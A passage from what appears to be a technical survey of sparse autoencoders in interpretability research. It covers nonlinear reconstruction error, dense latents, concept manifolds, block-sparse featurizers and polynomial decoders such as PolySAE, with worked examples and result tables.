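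A network might store one feature as a single number x, which is 0, 0.3 or 1 with equal probability. If the autoencoder has the correct atom but sets values below 0.5 to zero, its errors are 0, 0.3 and 0 respectively. The best linear function of x explains only 5% of the variance in this error, so the test would classify the other 95% as nonlinear, even though the network represents the feature linearly.

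A feature that is missing from the dictionary has the opposite effect. If its direction y has length 1 and is perpendicular to everything else, the error it leaves is (y·x)y, which is a linear function of x. Engels and colleagues accordingly divide the residual error into three sources:

e = missing features + dense component + errors introduced by the autoencoder

The dense component is anything in the activation that a few atoms cannot represent, such as noise or features with a nonlinear format. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, and that the autoencoder introduces most of the nonlinear error. If so, a nonlinear feature could be part of the linear error.

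They checked this with artificial activations. They passed an autoencoder's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known atoms, back through the autoencoder. They added noise to the inputs to imitate the dense component and to the outputs to imitate introduced errors. The estimates of the two components correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added. But when they built activations from random directions instead, the estimated nonlinear error changed with the number of missing features even without noise. The method therefore depends on how the features are arranged, and overlap between features can make ordinary missing features look like nonlinear error.

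Engels and colleagues tested whether a better choice of latents would reduce the error. They kept the dictionary fixed and chose the latents with gradient pursuit, using the same number of active latents for each token. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so a weak encoder is unlikely to explain most of it. Sparsity itself could still contribute, because any method that keeps only a few latents drops small components, much like the threshold in the example. They also found that a higher L0 reduces the nonlinear error, which fits this explanation. Other possible causes are concept manifolds and interactions between features, which would need a decoder that multiplies latents.

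### Dictionaries for a single domain

If much of the linear error comes from missing features, a dictionary that has fewer features to cover should have less of this error. To test this, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 activations from 195,000 medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. They compared these with general-purpose dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

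The medical dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more variance across all values of L0 and recovered more of the model's loss. Their latents were also more specific. For example, one responded to infectious mononucleosis, while a Gemma Scope latent active on the same kind of text responded to the word "often".

O'Neill and colleagues then applied the test from Engels and colleagues to Gemma 2 9B. A linear map predicted less of the medical dictionaries' residual error, and the size of that error was also harder to predict. They conclude that specialised training captures most of the relevant linear structure and leaves a smaller, more purely nonlinear remainder. The total error is clearly smaller and a larger share of it is nonlinear, but it is less clear whether the nonlinear error itself shrank. They define nonlinear error as a share of the activation's total variance and report a higher value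 for the medical dictionaries, which would mean that it grew.

Some of the improvement may come from the uniform text. O'Neill and colleagues converted all examples to a common format so that the dictionary would not need many latents for formatting, but ordinary clinical notes are messier. The result still supports the view that general dictionaries leave out many learnable features, and it offers researchers with a narrow question an alternative to training a much larger dictionary.

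### Latents that are active on many tokens

Sparse autoencoders also assume that each feature is rare. In practice, some latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers often regard these dense latents as a training fault. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from training or from the activations. They removed the subspace spanned by a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder's dense latents from the activations, then trained a new autoencoder on the rest, which had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not eliminate dense latents.

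Dense latents usually come in pairs with nearly opposite atoms. Gao and colleagues noticed such pairs in GPT-2 and suspected that training had gone wrong, with one latent cancelling false activations of the other. Sun and colleagues explain the pairs more simply. They argue that the activations vary in both directions along a line, and that representing both directions takes two latents because each latent is non-negative. The removal experiment supports their view, at least as an account of why dense latents exist.

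Some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant at every token. Others, near the model's output, promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. These made up 20% of the dense latents at layer 25. A third group affects how uncertain the model's prediction is.

One group of latents seems to change meaning with the text. The same pair of latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified one latent or the other while the model continued a text, then had a second language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. It rated the answer unclear in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. If the meaning of such a latent does change with the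 text, no fixed description of it can be correct.

These categories cover less than half of the dense latents. Some of the others may be blends of several sparse features. Even the real dense signals may not correspond to individual latents, because latents that are nearly always active together can reconstruct the same subspace in many ways. So the experiment shows that the activations contain a dense subspace, but not that each dense latent is a feature.

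Sparse codes represent dense signals inefficiently, because each one takes up an active latent on a large share of tokens. A signal spread over many dimensions may need more active latents than the sparsity limit allows, leaving part of it in the residual error. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small channel without a sparsity limit to the autoencoder, so that the latents can be used for sparse features.

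### How much residual errors disturb the model

In 2024 Gurnee compared the reconstruction errors of GPT-2 autoencoders with random errors. He replaced each residual stream activation with either its reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original, and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction. The divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the reconstruction as with the random point, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

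Gurnee found that neither shrinkage nor errors accumulating over many tokens explained the gap, which was about as large when he changed a single token. Many reconstructions did no more damage than random points, but others did far more. He called the errors pathological because they suggested that autoencoders systematically lose information the model needs.

The conclusion depends on what counts as a random error. Suppose a model has 768-dimensional activations but uses only 50 of those dimensions. A completely random error has on average 6.5% of its squared length in those 50 dimensions. An autoencoder's errors will tend to have more there, because activations vary little in the other dimensions and there is little to get wrong. An error of the same size with half its squared length in the 50 dimensions would have nearly eight times as much there as the random error, and would do more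 damage even if nothing were unusual about it.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, found that moving activations towards other real activations affected GPT-2's output more than moving them in completely random directions. Lee (2024) later pointed out a flaw in this comparison. A step from x towards another activation x′ follows x′ − x, so it also subtracts part of the original activation. The larger effect might come from that loss rather than from the new direction. Heimersheim has since added a note that he is less confident in the result.

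In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) replaced this baseline with random directions generated without using the original activation, and the KL divergence caused by residual errors was no longer unusually high. Gurnee's measurements remain valid, but they mostly show that GPT-2 tolerates completely random errors well. Residual errors still damage its predictions, about as much as expected for errors of their size in directions where activations normally vary.

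The same baseline can also test the atoms. If the dictionary contained the directions GPT-2 computes with, moving an activation along an atom should affect the output more than moving it along a baseline direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* reports that this was true for some autoencoders but not others, depending on their design and L0. Atoms from sparser autoencoders (lower L0) had larger effects. Atoms from autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output, instead of only the activation, did not have larger effects than atoms from ordinary ones.

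## Decoders built from groups of directions

If a linear decoder uses many atoms to represent one concept manifold, such as the circle of weekdays, it makes sense to build the dictionary from blocks rather than single atoms. A block is a small group of atoms that the encoder switches on or off together.

### Concept manifolds in language models

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for concept manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote prompts that varied one quantity, such as the temperature outside, and recorded the layer 19 activation at the last token. They projected the activations onto their first few principal components. The activations for weekdays formed a circle, those for years a helix, and those for colours a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness.

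These pictures are weak evidence on their own, because prompts that differ in only one quantity will usually give activations near some curve. Bhalla and colleagues therefore tested whether the model uses the position on the curve. They divided each quantity into 5 to 10 ranges, averaged the activations within each range, and moved one prompt's activation in small steps from each average to the next. The model's predictions, such as the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" for temperature, changed smoothly. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found something similar in Mistral-7B, where moving an activation around the ring of months or weekdays changed the model's probabilities for their names.

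Concept manifolds are a smaller departure from the linear representation hypothesis than they may seem. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

in which each active concept contributes one point from its manifold, and few concepts are active at once. If every manifold is a straight ray, this is the linear representation hypothesis. In the general case the contributions still add, but a concept may need more than one direction. A circle has only one degree of freedom, the angle, yet it spans a plane, so a linear decoder needs two directions to represent it.

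### Covering a circle with single atoms

Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on zero. The decoder has n atoms at equal angles, and one latent may be active at a time. For an activation at an angle θ from the nearest atom, the best latent value is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin²θ. Averaging over all angles up to π/n on either side of the atom gives the unexplained variance:

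U = ½(1 − sin(2π/n)/(2π/n))

| Dictionary | Part of the circle per unit | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 atoms | 90° | 18.2% |
| 8 atoms | 45° | 5.0% |
| 16 atoms | 22.5° | 1.3% |
| One block of two atoms | 360° | 0% |

The block has no error because its two perpendicular atoms, u and v, can form any point in the plane as z₁u + z₂v. This comparison favours the block somewhat, since the block uses two numbers per activation. An ordinary autoencoder with two active latents could also reach zero error with four atoms, u, −u, v and −v.

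The 16-atom dictionary explains 98.7% of the variance, but each latent detects only a narrow arc, and the score doesn't show that the 16 latents belong together. How much this matters depends on the concept. If the circle held only seven points, one for each day of the week, seven atoms would reconstruct it perfectly, and the latent for Tuesday would be easy to understand. The code would lose only the order of the days, which a researcher could still read from the directions of the atoms. But for a continuous quantity such as hue, the boundaries between the arcs are arbitrary.

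Dalili and Mahdavi proved that the number of atoms can grow much faster in higher dimensions. Consider a feature of strength t that fills at least a patch of a d-dimensional subspace. If fewer than d latents may be active, say k, then keeping every reconstruction within a distance ε requires at least

C·(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

atoms, where C does not depend on ε. For the circle, d is 2 and k is 1, so halving the permitted distance doubles this minimum. With d = 4 and k = 1, it multiplies the minimum by eight. Once k reaches d, d atoms are enough if latents can be negative. The theorem does not cover a thin curve that winds through many dimensions without filling a patch of them, and such a curve might need fewer atoms.

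An L1 penalty can favour extra atoms even when enough latents are allowed to be active. For example, reconstructing the point on the circle halfway between u and v from both atoms takes two latents of 0.71, with a penalty of 1.41λ. An additional atom pointing straight at the point would reduce the penalty to λ. Absorption reduces the penalty in the same way. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that, for a feature spread evenly over a sphere, some extra atom always lowers the loss if λ is not too large and the latents are chosen optimally. Their proof doesn't apply to TopK, which has no L1 penalty.

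### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold that spans k dimensions:

- **Capture:** a fixed group S of at most k atoms reconstructs the whole manifold. For every point x on it, ‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε, where the sum runs over the atoms in S.
- **Shattering:** each atom covers its own region, and atoms for different regions are rarely active together. The 16 atoms on the circle are an example.
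- **Dilution:** several atoms are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The sets overlap, but no group of k atoms is enough.

They call the last two *tiling*, and all three are compatible with low reconstruction error.

Their subspace recovery theorem gives conditions under which low error does imply capture. The dictionary must contain k atoms that span the same subspace as the manifold, and the cosine similarity between any two atoms must be below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. If the error on the manifold is then at most λ, an ideal sparse code captures the manifold to within a constant multiple of λ. For a circle, k is 2, so the similarity limit is 0.33. The 16-atom dictionary has low error and contains perpendicular pairs that span the plane, but the theorem does not apply because neighbouring atoms have a similarity of 0.92.

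The theorem is hard to use as a guarantee for trained autoencoders. It assumes that the right group of atoms already exists, and its ideal code comes from a form of matching pursuit instead of a one-step encoder. It also allows negative latents. A standard autoencoder's latents are non-negative, so two atoms can reach less than half of a circle centred on zero, and the autoencoder cannot capture such a circle in the strict sense.

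Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic activations from 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents at values of k from 3 to 25, then measured how well a few atoms reconstructed each manifold's contribution. The manifolds shattered at low k and were diluted at high k.

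Capture worked best at intermediate values of k, but two analyses in the paper gave different values. Reconstruction scores peaked near k = 4, while latents formed the clearest groups around k = 8 to 16. Four of these manifolds span between ten and eleven dimensions on average, so the range of 8 to 16 is closer to what capture should require.

Bhalla and colleagues tested five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. The reconstruction of each manifold kept improving as they allowed more latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold spans. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that respond to the last digit and others that respond to the decade. These latents are interpretable, but none alone shows that the model arranges years along a helix.

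Researchers can try to reassemble the pieces after training. Bhalla and colleagues set sᵢ to 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not, and fitted an Ising model, borrowed from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The hᵢ account for how often each latent is active. Jᵢⱼ then measures how strongly two latents tend to be active together or apart, given all the others. Captured manifolds give positive couplings, shattered manifolds give negative ones, and diluted manifolds give a mixture. This method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a previously unknown group for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Grouping atoms by cosine similarity failed because atoms that span a subspace can be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the coupling method an unreliable workaround, since many latents respond to more than one concept.

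### Three block-sparse featurizers

The alternative is to build the groups into the autoencoder. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, describe three designs, which they call block-sparse featurizers. The dictionary has G blocks of r atoms each. If D_g is the matrix of atoms in block g, and z_g is the list of its r latents, the reconstruction is

x̂ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G.

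Written out atom by atom, this is still a weighted sum of atoms. The decoder remains linear in the code, and any ordinary decoder with G × r atoms could produce the same output. The difference is in which codes the encoder may return. At most a few blocks are active, but all r latents in an active block can take any value, positive or negative. (Quadratic latents are another way to represent a manifold with one unit.)

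| Design | Code | Extra constraint or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | z = Πₖ(Wx + b) | Limit on the overall size of each D_g |
| Grassmannian | z = Πₖ(γDᵀx) | Atoms within a block are perpendicular and of length 1 |
| Group Lasso | z_g = max(1 − θ_g/‖u_g‖, 0)·u_g, where u = Wx + b | Penalty λ(‖z₁‖ + … + ‖z_G‖) |

Πₖ applies TopK to blocks: it keeps the k blocks with the greatest length ‖z_g‖ and sets the rest to zero. The Grassmannian design reuses the atoms as encoder weights and learns only one extra number, γ, to correct the scale. The Group Lasso design reintroduces shrinkage, because it shortens every block by θ_g and sets blocks shorter than θ_g to zero. For example, with θ_g = 1, the latents (3, −4) become (2.4, −3.2), and their length falls from 5 to 4. Their direction is unchanged, whereas ReLU would have set the −4 to zero and moved the point to another part of the manifold.

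All three designs select blocks by length because a single latent in a block has no meaning of its own. Rotating a block's atoms within their subspace, and its latents to match, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Fel and colleagues interpret each block by its length, which shows how strongly the concept is present, and by the position of its contribution D_g z_g, which shows where on the manifold the activation lies.

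They tried this on InceptionV1, an image model whose curve-detecting neurons each respond to a limited range of orientations. The latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder divide up the orientations similarly, but a single Grassmannian block with 16 atoms stayed active for all of them. About 59% of the block's variance followed a pattern that repeats every 360 degrees of orientation. Another 18% followed one that repeats every 180 degrees, which would explain why some of the neurons don't distinguish a curve from the same curve turned upside down.

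### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues also tested the designs on synthetic data whose underlying factors were known. They placed 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space, half of them straight segments and half curved manifolds, and made each data point by adding contributions from four factors. For each factor, they chose the block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence and measured how much of the factor's contribution that block alone reconstructed. For TopK, they allowed as many atoms as the factor had dimensions.

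| Method | Average R² per factor |
|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | about 0.53 |
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Oracle that knows which subspaces are active | about 0.99 |

R² is the fraction of variance explained. The data exactly fit the structural assumption built into the blocks, and each method's score comes from its best settings. The result therefore shows that training can find the manifolds when the assumption holds, but gives little evidence of how often it holds in real networks.

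The score on this test depends on adding subspaces together as well as on learning them. A fourth method, a mixture of factor analysers, also learns low-dimensional subspaces but treats each activation as coming from only one of them. It scored 0.38. When Fel and colleagues kept its subspaces but let each activation be a sum of several, the score rose to 0.88.

### Description length and block size

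Reconstruction error is not enough to choose the block size. In tests on the vision model DINOv3, the error fell whenever Fel and colleagues added blocks, allowed more to be active or made them larger. In the extreme case, a single block with as many atoms as the activation has dimensions would reconstruct all activations perfectly but reveal nothing about them.

They therefore chose the block size by *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. To set the accuracy, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and ran simple classifiers on the result. Image classification and segmentation barely suffered until R² fell to about 0.8, so the main analysis tolerated a loss of 20% of the variance. The description length has four parts:

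L = log₂(number of ways to choose k of G blocks) + L(latents) + L(residual error) + L(dictionary)/N

The last part is the number of bits needed to encode the dictionary, divided by the number of activations that use it, N. A latent coordinate with variance σ² takes ½log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits, where δ is the tolerated squared error. If its variance is 15 times δ, it takes two bits.

Blocks save the most bits in identifying which atoms are active. Choosing 32 of 8,192 blocks takes about 300 bits. If each block has three atoms, choosing the same number of atoms individually (96 of 24,576) takes about 900 bits. Larger blocks also leave a smaller residual error but require transmitting more latents, so the total number of bits is lowest at some intermediate block size.

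For the Grassmannian design, the best block size was two to four atoms, and blocks beat single atoms at every dictionary width and sparsity tested. The advantage was less clear for the Vanilla design, where the best size ranged from one to three. Sizes close to the best one also did almost as well, and Fel and colleagues are more confident in the general preference for small blocks than in any particular size.

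They then measured how many dimensions the blocks use. The average stable rank levelled off at about three, even when blocks had 16 atoms, and they conclude that DINOv3's concepts are typically two- to four-dimensional. But the effective rank, reported in their appendix, was roughly 60% to 66% of the maximum for 16-atom blocks in the Vanilla and Grassmannian designs, or about ten dimensions. The stable rank depends heavily on the strongest direction, while the effective rank gives more weight to weak ones. A typical large block therefore seems to have a few strong directions and many weaker ones, and it is unclear whether the weaker ones belong to the same concept.

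### Blocks for language models

These results come mostly from vision, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks are a poor match for language, where features may be hierarchical or depend on earlier text. But Dalili and Mahdavi applied blocks to GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. Their design keeps a fixed number of groups and penalizes the singular values of each group's weights, so that a group can use fewer dimensions than it has.

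In Mistral-7B, 77 latents from an ordinary autoencoder and 8 groups from a grouped one were selected for their responses to the names of months. The 12 main latents supplied 28% of the activity among the selected latents, whereas the two main groups supplied 67% of the activity among the selected groups. Within the strongest group, the average positions of the months formed a complete ring in calendar order. On GPT-2, with matched budgets, the grouped autoencoder had less absorption than the ordinary one and predicted members of a concept family better from a few coordinates, but its reconstruction was worse.

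Some researchers think single directions are often enough. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained ordinary autoencoders on two text-embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. If each of these latents only covered part of a curve, one would expect them to become narrower as the dictionary grew. Their persistence suggests that many features in such models do not need a block of directions.

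### Manifolds that split across blocks

Training does not always put a whole manifold in one block, even though a block has room for it. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained the Grassmannian design on similar synthetic data, with 256 blocks of three atoms for 128 factors. The best-matching block reached an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the atoms of an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of parameters. Grouping those atoms after training raised the ordinary autoencoder's score to as much as 0.65, or 0.59 when some factors tended to occur together. The blocks scored 0.77 in both cases. Fel and colleagues report much higher scores for the design, 0.93 to 0.97, perhaps because their figures come from the best of many settings.

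The shortfall came largely from manifolds that split between two blocks. Different manifolds split in different training runs, and every factor fitted into one block in at least one of ten runs, so none was too complicated for a single block. Changing the number of blocks did not help. Allowing more active blocks made things worse, and with eight active blocks for four factors, every factor split.

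The two blocks usually held perpendicular parts of the same manifold. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the manifold at about the same time, and their subspaces overlapped more for a while, then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. By then each block reconstructed something that the other missed, so training did not remove either. Jerpelea and Ananthram acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. Two complementary halves should work best together, but the pairs were not often active together.

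Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, uses the temporary overlap to make the blocks compete:

1. For each activation, go through the blocks from longest to shortest.
2. Skip a block if its overlap with one already accepted is above 0.1, and record a win for the accepted block.
3. Stop when k blocks have been accepted.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins excludes the other permanently.

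Two competing blocks can no longer be active together, so each has to learn the whole manifold. Their overlap then grows until the last rule removes one of the blocks. On the data with correlated factors, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

Blocks can also be too large for a concept, and some combined up to three unrelated straight features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing one-, two- and three-atom blocks, which could in principle have reached a lower loss, but this failed under all four selection rules they tested. For example, with ordinary TopK, the three-atom blocks tended to be longest and ended up representing the straight features. Features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training, and moving them later would have raised the loss for a long time.

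### Guiding blocks with labelled objects

Nobody knows the true manifolds in real activations, so it is harder to tell whether a block holds one concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that the value of directions or groups depends on whether they capture the distinction a researcher is studying. Chang and Krutsylo (2026) tested this for objects in photographs in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, using images in which people had outlined 75 kinds of object.

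Their method keeps the Vanilla design but changes the initialization and the loss. For each kind of object, one block starts with the strongest directions in the activations of image patches showing that object. After a period of ordinary training, the method adds two terms to the loss. The first trains a chosen block to reconstruct, by itself, the difference between the average activation on the object and the average elsewhere in the image. The second trains a block to be more active on the object than on the background.

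The table compares versions with 4,096 blocks of 12 atoms. "Capture" here means the share of the object–background difference that one block reconstructs, which is different from capturing a manifold.

| Version | Capture | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 21.4% | 80.4% |
| Object-based start only | 23.6% | 79.6% |
| Full method | 42.8% | 76.9% |

Without guidance, even the best block held only about a fifth of the information that separates an object from its surroundings. Guidance doubled this share, but more than half of the information still lay outside the chosen block, and explained variance fell by 3.4 points. Some of the gain is expected because the loss directly rewards a high score. An object may also involve several concepts, such as its shape and material, so a perfect score may not be the right goal. The codes are also not very sparse, since a code with 32 active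 blocks has up to 384 non-zero numbers for a 768-dimensional activation.

Two further tests, on smaller dictionaries of 75 blocks, depend less directly on the training loss. Chang and Krutsylo used language models to judge whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block shared a specific meaning. The answer was yes for 93% of pairs with the full method and 60% with Vanilla blocks. They also withheld about half of the object categories from the guidance, then used separate labelled images to pick the best block for each withheld category. The chosen block detected the object in 66% of the image crops that contained it, compared with 57% for Vanilla, at a false-positive rate of about 5% for both.

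## Decoders that multiply latents

Blocks change which atoms can be active together, but the decoder still adds up their contributions. A polynomial decoder also adds terms for products of latents, so two latents can jointly contribute something that neither contributes alone. The usual motivation comes from language. For example, when latents for stars and coffee are both active, the decoder might need to add a direction for Starbucks, which is neither a star nor a drink.

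### One product, four ways to decode it

Take two independent features, z₁ and z₂, each present (1) half the time and absent (0) otherwise. Suppose the network computes

x = (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂),

so that the third coordinate is 1 only when both features are present. The variances of the three coordinates are 1/4, 1/4 and 3/16, which add up to 11/16.

A linear decoder with one latent per feature rebuilds the first two coordinates exactly. Its best approximation of the third is ½z₁ + ½z₂ − ¼, which gives −0.25 when both features are absent, 0.25 when one is present and 0.75 when both are. The correct values are 0, 0 and 1. The squared error is 1/16 in every case, which leaves 1/11 of the variance (9.1%) unexplained. Adding the term z₁z₂ to the decoder removes this error, but so does adding a third latent and keeping the decoder linear.

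| Decoder | Latents | Average number active | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | first feature, second feature | 1 | 9.1% |
| With product term | first feature, second feature | 1 | 0% |
| Linear | first feature, second feature, both | 1.25 | 0% |
| Linear | only the first, only the second, both | 0.75 | 0% |

An ordinary encoder can compute all of these codes. It gets the latent for "both" from the third coordinate alone, and the latent for "only the first" by subtracting the third coordinate from the first. Reconstruction error therefore can't show whether the network combines two features or has a third one.

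The last row has the sparsest code because a single latent replaces the two general ones whenever both features are present. This is absorption again, and adding a product term to the decoder does not remove the incentive for it. When the number of active latents is fixed, training could still favor the compound latent, since using it allows another latent to be active.

If 100 features combine freely in pairs, a linear dictionary needs up to 4,950 extra atoms, and it cannot record that the atom for "star and coffee" is related to the atom for "star". A product decoder could in principle build all the combinations by reusing the 100 original latents.

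### Lists of directions and products of parts

Researchers have used the tensor product representation, which Smolensky proposed in 1990, to find product structure in several networks. It describes a structured input as a set of fillers in roles, such as "chef" in the role of subject. Each filler and each role has its own vector, and the representation of a pair contains every product of an entry of the filler's vector with an entry of the role's vector. The representation of the whole input is the sum of its pairs' representations.

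Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, specified fillers and roles by hand for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", then fitted this format, followed by a linear map, to models' activations on those sentences. It explained over 90% of the variance in three text-embedding models and over 60% in three language models. In small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six-number sequences, it explained 94%, and the networks produced the right output 99.97% of the time when given the fitted vectors.

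These results don't show that a decoder has to multiply latents. Once the filler and role vectors are fixed, each filler-role pair has a fixed vector, so a linear decoder with one atom per pair would fit at least as well. Zhang and McCoy object to such a decoder because it would need a very large number of atoms for natural language and because separate atoms hide how the pairs are related.

The same representation can be described both as a list of directions and as products of shared vectors. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Earlier work had found 192 directions in its activations, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. The new probe learned a vector for each square and a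 vector for each state and combined them by multiplication. It identified the states of the squares with 99% accuracy, as the separate directions did, but used 58% as many parameters. A version with more dimensions reproduced the separate directions almost exactly. Both descriptions are valid, but the product description is more compact and shows that the directions share parts.

Multiplying latents also can't recover every structure of this kind. Suppose a code has separate latents for "actor", "chef", "subject" and "object". If all four have the same activations for "the actor sees the chef" and "the chef sees the actor", their products are the same too. A decoder can produce different outputs for the two sentences only if their codes differ, for example because one latent means "actor as subject".

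### How PolySAE works

*PolySAE* (Koromilas et al., ICML 2026) has the most thoroughly tested decoder of this kind. It changes only the decoder. The encoder is still a linear map followed by ReLU and a selection rule such as TopK, so each latent still responds to one direction in the activation.

Giving every pair of latents its own vector would be impractical. With 16,384 latents there are 134 million pairs, and their vectors would contain about 103 billion numbers for GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations. PolySAE instead computes its products in a small space that all latents share:

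1. Project the code: p = Uᵀz. The matrix U has one row per latent and 768 columns, so p is a list of 768 weighted sums of latents.
2. Square each of the first 64 entries of p, and also cube them.
3. Combine the three lists: x̂ = b_dec + C₁p + λ₂C₂p² + λ₃C₃p³.

Here p² and p³ are the lists of 64 squares and 64 cubes. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are learned matrices, and λ₂ and λ₃ are learned numbers that weight the quadratic and cubic terms. If λ₂ and λ₃ are both zero, the decoder is an ordinary linear one with the dictionary C₁Uᵀ. For the Pythia and Gemma models, Koromilas and colleagues used 128 squares and 128 cubes.

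Training keeps the columns of U perpendicular and of length 1, so that no two columns learn the same combination of latents. After every gradient step, it replaces U with the orthonormal factor Q from its QR decomposition, which writes U as Q times an upper triangular matrix. This constraint doesn't restrict the linear part: C₁Uᵀ can still equal any dictionary, because U has as many columns as the activation has dimensions and C₁ is unconstrained.

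PolySAE adds about 688,000 parameters (2.7%) to a standard GPT-2 autoencoder with 16,384 latents, which has 25.2 million. C₁ accounts for 768² of the added parameters, C₂ and C₃ together for 768 × 128, and the λs for the other two. Training PolySAE took 108 minutes, compared with 90 for the standard autoencoder, and used 10% more GPU memory.

### What one pair contributes

Let u_ir be the entry of U for latent i in column r, and let c_r be column r of C₂. The quadratic term, before the factor λ₂, is

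Σ_r c_r(u_1r z₁ + u_2r z₂ + …)².

Define q_ij = Σ_r u_ir u_jr c_r, a vector in activation space that depends only on the trained weights. Multiplying out the squares turns the quadratic term into

Σ_i z_i² q_ii + 2 Σ_{i<j} z_i z_j q_ij.

The pair (i, j) therefore adds 2λ₂z_i z_j q_ij to the reconstruction. The first sum contains the squares of single latents, so the quadratic term doesn't only capture interactions. If only latent i is active, the reconstruction still includes λ₂z_i²q_ii, and the cubic term adds a multiple of z_i³. Doubling z_i doubles the latent's linear contribution, quadruples the quadratic one and multiplies the cubic one by eight, so its total contribution follows a curve instead of a straight line as z_i grows. The polynomial terms could therefore lower the error by fitting this curve for single latents, without combining any features.

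The decoder can cancel the squares, but it then needs two of the 64 columns for one pure product. For example, with two latents and the columns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the first entry of p is 0.71(z₁ + z₂), the second is 0.71(z₁ − z₂), and the difference of their squares is 2z₁z₂. The main experiments have 64 active latents at each token, which gives 64 squares and 2,016 pairs. All their vectors q_ij are combinations of the same 64 columns of C₂, so PolySAE can represent patterns shared by many pairs but not an arbitrary correction for each pair.

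### Atoms that depend on context

In a linear decoder, a small increase in latent i always moves the reconstruction along the same atom. In PolySAE, it moves the reconstruction along

d_i + 2λ₂(z₁q_i1 + z₂q_i2 + …) + a cubic part,

where d_i is the latent's column in the linear dictionary. The direction changes with the other active latents, and with the size of latent i itself. In the opening example, the effective atom of the first latent is (1, 0, 0) when the second is off and (1, 0, 1) when it is on.

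Multiplying latents makes it harder to measure how much each one contributes to the reconstruction. When both features are present, deleting the first latent changes the reconstruction by (1, 0, 1), and deleting the second changes it by (0, 1, 1). Deleting both changes it by (1, 1, 1) rather than the sum, (1, 1, 2), because the product disappears only once. Researchers who rank latents by the effect of deleting each one would count the product twice.

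The decoder also uses less context than its formula suggests. In all the reported experiments, C₁ is a square matrix, and almost every square matrix is invertible. The decoder's linear part is y = C₁p, so p = C₁⁻¹y, and the squares and cubes depend only on y. So PolySAE computes an ordinary linear reconstruction and adds a correction that is a fixed polynomial in it. It follows that two codes with the same linear sum always get the same correction, whichever latents they use. If a third latent has an atom that points along the sum of the "star" and "coffee" atoms, it can produce the Starbucks correction by itself.

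### Reconstruction error

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE and standard autoencoders on the residual streams of four models, with three ways of selecting or ordering latents. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active. They trained both designs in each pair on the same number of tokens (300 million for GPT-2 and 500 million for the other models). The table shows the squared error of the standard design first, then that of PolySAE.

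| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
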